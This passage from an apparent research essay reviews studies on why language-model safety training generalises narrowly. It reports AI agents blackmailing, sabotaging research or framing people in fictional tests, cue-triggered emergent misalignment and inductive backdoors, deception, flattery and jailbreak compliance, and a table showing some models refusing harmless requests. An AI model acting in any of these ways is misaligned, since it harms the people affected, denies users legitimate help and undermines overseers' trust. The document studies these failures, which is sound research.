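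These measurements sometimes let a developer decide whether to continue training. If the whole interval for unusual requests lies well below the accuracy they need, and the curve has predicted the held-back scores, they should change the recipe before buying more compute. If the whole interval lies above that accuracy and they can afford the forecast cost, the behaviour is probably just slow to learn. If the interval covers both possibilities, the run has not gone far enough to tell them apart, and a positive control may do so at a lower cost than a longer run.

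## What safety-trained language models show

Nobody can write down the exact function that a safe assistant should compute, so developers can't set its weights by hand or calculate how many queries a search for them would need. But they can train copies of a model on different data and measure how well a trained behaviour carries over to new inputs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published such experiments on models close to the ones they deploy.

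### Training on documents about AI behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether a model behaves better after training on texts in which AI systems behave well. The researchers used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Two copies went through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens), such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a choice and takes the right action. The other trained on the same number of documents in which the AI system takes the harmful action. The third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

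The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the copies scored in the expected order, with the first copy best and the second worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. The two midtrained copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. In tests where the model acted as an agent, for instance on coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

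The researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, which would make the behaviour slow to learn. They tried only one amount, so the experiment cannot test this directly. But both midtrained copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. The documents therefore seem to have changed how the model behaved in chats, while the choices the fictional AI systems made had no consistent effect. More documents of the same kind might only strengthen whatever the two sets had in common. The researchers raise the possibility that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model.

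The data may also have been consistent with more than one behaviour. A model can learn to predict stories about an honest AI system without becoming more honest in its own answers. Later training may also be the cause, since the effects close to the documents tended to disappear during the training on reasoning problems. In that case, the model learned something and then lost it. A limit on what the model can express is the least likely explanation, because scores on six of the seven chat tests rose as reinforcement learning went on.

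### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic got a trained behaviour to generalise much further. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In their tests, the model acted as an agent in a fictional company and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took such an action in 22% of the tests. They then trained copies of the model on several datasets.

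| Further training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

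The starting model already declined in 78% of the tests, so it could produce the right action in such scenarios. Training on more of the same data, nearly three times as many tokens, cut the rate from 3% to 1%. But a shortage of training cannot be the main reason the plain refusals did so little, because the advice dataset was a tenth of their size and worked far better. The advice dataset does differ in that the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

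The reasons may have helped by ruling out competing rules. A rule such as "decline in office dramas like this one" fits a plain refusal but not an answer that explains why blackmail is wrong. The reasons may also have made the search easier, as intermediate labels do for parity. Either way, the quality of the written answers mattered a great deal. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19% instead of 1%.

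Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour, which showed a larger difference between the datasets. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, while the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, was also trained on scenarios like the tests. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

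Training on more scenarios similar to those in the first tests reduced misalignment on those tests from 22% to 1%. A developer who saw only these results might reasonably have continued that training. The audits suggest that the extra training would have gone into a narrow fix, but they don't show whether ten or a hundred times as many scenarios would eventually have produced a general one.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the original failure on gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. To test this explanation, they added tool descriptions to the training conversations and made the instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, but misaligned actions in the agent tests still fell noticeably faster during reinforcement learning. This is hard to explain by a limit on what the network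 can express, because the network and the users' requests stayed the same.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In a separate experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories alone had a significant effect with only 14 million tokens, about 4% of the amount in OpenAI's study. This weakens the idea that OpenAI used too few documents, although the models, texts and tests all differed.

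The later training also differed. The improvements from Anthropic's documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training used problems about harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and reasoning. Perhaps documents have a lasting effect only if later training gives the model occasions to use what it learned from them. Pairing each set of documents with each kind of reinforcement learning could test this.

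Despite these successes, Anthropic's own researchers do not regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement covers many training efforts and, taken alone, is compatible with all four explanations. The studies below give a more specific reason why a behaviour may stay in a narrow context.

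### Cues that mark the training data

Developers assemble safety training from many separate datasets, each with its own style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models link behaviours to incidental features such as style. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered the habit of correcting the user.

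Murray and colleagues built a search tool that writes prompts, scores the answers and concentrates on the kinds of prompt that cause failures. It found misplaced behaviours in every model they tested, from four companies and one open project. They then traced many of the failures in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, to particular patterns in that data. Experiments that changed the data supported these explanations. The links between the patterns and the failures persisted through further training with reinforcement learning.

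In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. Using the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, they first trained a model with 1 billion weights to mix two response patterns about equally. One pattern answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and the other does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, training only on questions with label A.

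Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, but under label B it fell from 40% to zero. Training only on label B had the opposite effect. The model had scored 65% before any of this training, so weights that answer the questions well exist. The training only had to make one response pattern more common, not teach the model how to answer.

A simplified model explains why more training makes this failure worse. Suppose that training can change only the shares of the two patterns, and that a fraction w of the responses follow the first. Under gradient ascent on the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares grows at the rate

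2 × w × (1 − w) × (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards of the two patterns on the training questions. The pattern with the higher reward therefore approaches 100%, and its behaviour under the other label does not enter the formula at all. Barzdukas and colleagues prove the same for any number of patterns. They also prove that if two patterns tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead. When the data leave a choice between two rules, the model's earlier habits can therefore decide it.

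The result was similar in models from other families and in one with 27 billion weights. It also held when two different collections of questions replaced the two labels, which suggests that the subject matter itself can be the cue. In another version, the questions had dates. Training on questions from 2025 improved the answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve the answers for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year would still see it fail on the next year's questions.

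Barzdukas and colleagues installed the response patterns deliberately, so their experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a related failure without teaching the model to respond to a cue. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested ways of preventing or repairing it.

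In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. The rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code data. With this formatting cue, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. In a second experiment, the model was trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. It could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained the cue.

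One would expect this if the helpful conversations did not determine how the model behaves when the cue is present. Ordinary chats rarely look like the code data, so a model fits them equally well whether it behaves well everywhere or only in ordinary chats. More examples of the same kind do little to distinguish these two possibilities, as in the toy tasks where networks with identical training scores followed different rules. A smaller number of good examples that contain the cue would test this better, and perhaps also be more effective at repairing the behaviour.

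Narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes models that extended behaviours far beyond very narrow training data, in ways that were hard to predict from the data. So when safety training fails to change behaviour broadly, the cause is probably not that a small amount of further training can only have local effects.

Changing the training method does not reliably protect a model from misleading cues. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods: imitating good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and learning from answers marked as good or bad. The researchers made a misleading pattern in the training data either weak (10%) or strong (90%). Performance was often worse when the pattern was strong, and no method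 was best on every task.

Training can even remove a behaviour that a model already shows on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a prompt tells the model to write formally if a flag is 0 and informally if it is 1, and the model does so. If the flag is 0 in every later training example, the data fit both following the flag and ignoring it. After such training, language models often ignore the flag and write formally in both cases. They are more likely to keep following a setting if it takes several values in training, although small changes in wording can alter the outcome. This resembles starting a network at a known solution and finding that training moves it away. The model could express the wanted behaviour, since it did so before training, but nothing in the training data favoured keeping that behaviour.

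### Repairs found by automated researchers

If a lack of variety in the data often causes narrow behaviour, fixes chosen for their effect on several different tests should generalise more widely. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence for this on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce these failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

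For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

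The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raises a model from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A method that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three benchmarks would therefore get 0 overall, even though the ordinary mean of its scores is 0.6.

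For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran further tests on methods that did well on this benchmark. These methods reduced the failure in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model holds open-ended conversations with the trained one. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

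At least on the inputs where they improved, the small models could express better behaviour than they had shown, and half an hour of suitable training was enough to find it. This rules out inexpressibility for that part of each failure, and search-hardness for the successful methods. The results do not show whether longer training with the original methods would also have worked. Optimising on a single benchmark may have failed because more behaviours can score well on one benchmark than on several from different sources.

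The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and only the best went on to the later tests. A developer who had tried only one method without success would have learned little about what the model could do. For seven of the failures, the best method also beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be somewhat too high.

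### Model size and the amount of safety training

There is little evidence on whether a larger model or a longer training run would extend a safety behaviour to new inputs without any change to the data. Kutasov and colleagues write that they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale, although they saw improvements in every production model that used them.

Comparisons between released models are hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues ran their search tool on all three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The table gives the share of the 75 prompts from each search that caused the failure. The tool selected these prompts for causing trouble, so the figures are far above the rates in ordinary use.

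| Failure | Haiku 4.5 (smallest) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses code unnecessarily | 28% | 15% | 32% |
| Focuses on the task and ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Wrongly contradicts the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Only the tendency to contradict the user falls steadily with size. Refusals drop sharply between the two larger models, and better training data could account for the whole drop, even though it looks like a size threshold. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Opus 4.5 was the first production model to use their improved safety training, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the scenarios that resembled the tests.

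Experiments that hold the data fixed show no general benefit from size either. In Barzdukas and colleagues' study, the 27-billion-weight model followed the cue in the same way as the 1-billion-weight model. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on larger models, but they tested only two model sizes for each failure, so their results do not show whether larger models need less safety training or generalize further from it.

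Kutasov and colleagues give the clearest numbers on the effect of the amount of training. The rate fell from 3% at about 30 million tokens to 1% at 85 million. If it stayed inversely proportional to the amount of data, 850 million tokens would bring it to 0.1%. But these two points also fit a curve that levels off just below 1%, so, like the early scores of a reinforcement learning run, they cannot determine a ceiling. Both also come from scenarios close to the training data. On the separate audits, where the developer most needs to know the trend, the small advice dataset did better than either amount.

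In OpenAI's study, most chat scores improved during reinforcement learning that contained no safety training. Total training compute can therefore affect safety behaviour through training meant for something else. To measure the effect of safety training itself, a developer would have to vary its amount separately from other training, at several model sizes, and test each model on inputs both close to the training data and far from it.

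### What success under other data or prompts proves

Most of these studies work like positive controls, showing that the model can express the trained behaviour on the inputs tested. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' advice dataset shows this for the blackmail tests.

When a new prompt alone makes a model behave correctly, this is in one way stronger evidence that the model can express the behaviour, because its weights already produce it without further training. But the prompt is part of the input, and the model may still fail without it. For example, an assistant that asks for approval before transferring money when the prompt includes a reminder may not ask when the reminder is missing.

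In a decoder-only transformer, a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt affects later tokens only through the numbers that the attention heads retrieve from the instruction's tokens. Those numbers are the same for every request, so a developer could store them inside the network and leave out the instruction. The assistant would then ask for approval by default. This proves that a slightly extended network can express the default behaviour, but not that training will find it.

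Success on some inputs does not show that one rule covers all of them, as with a control that trains only on contractor requests. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, one model was trained under label A and another under label B. Each does well under its own label, but neither works under both.

Larger samples do not solve this problem if they come from the same kind of input. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the harmful training examples all concerned one topic. The researchers asked the model eight standard questions 100 times each, and it gave no misaligned answers. If no failures occur in 800 independent answers, the true rate for those questions is probably below about 0.4%. But when the researchers reworded one of the questions to touch on the harmful topic, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

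The developer of the approval assistant should therefore test one trained model on every kind of request it may receive, with and without reminders in the prompt, and in formats that resemble each of its training datasets. Even if a few payment examples teach the model to ask before making payments, the developer would need another test to find out whether it also asks before a third kind of action that appears in none of its examples.
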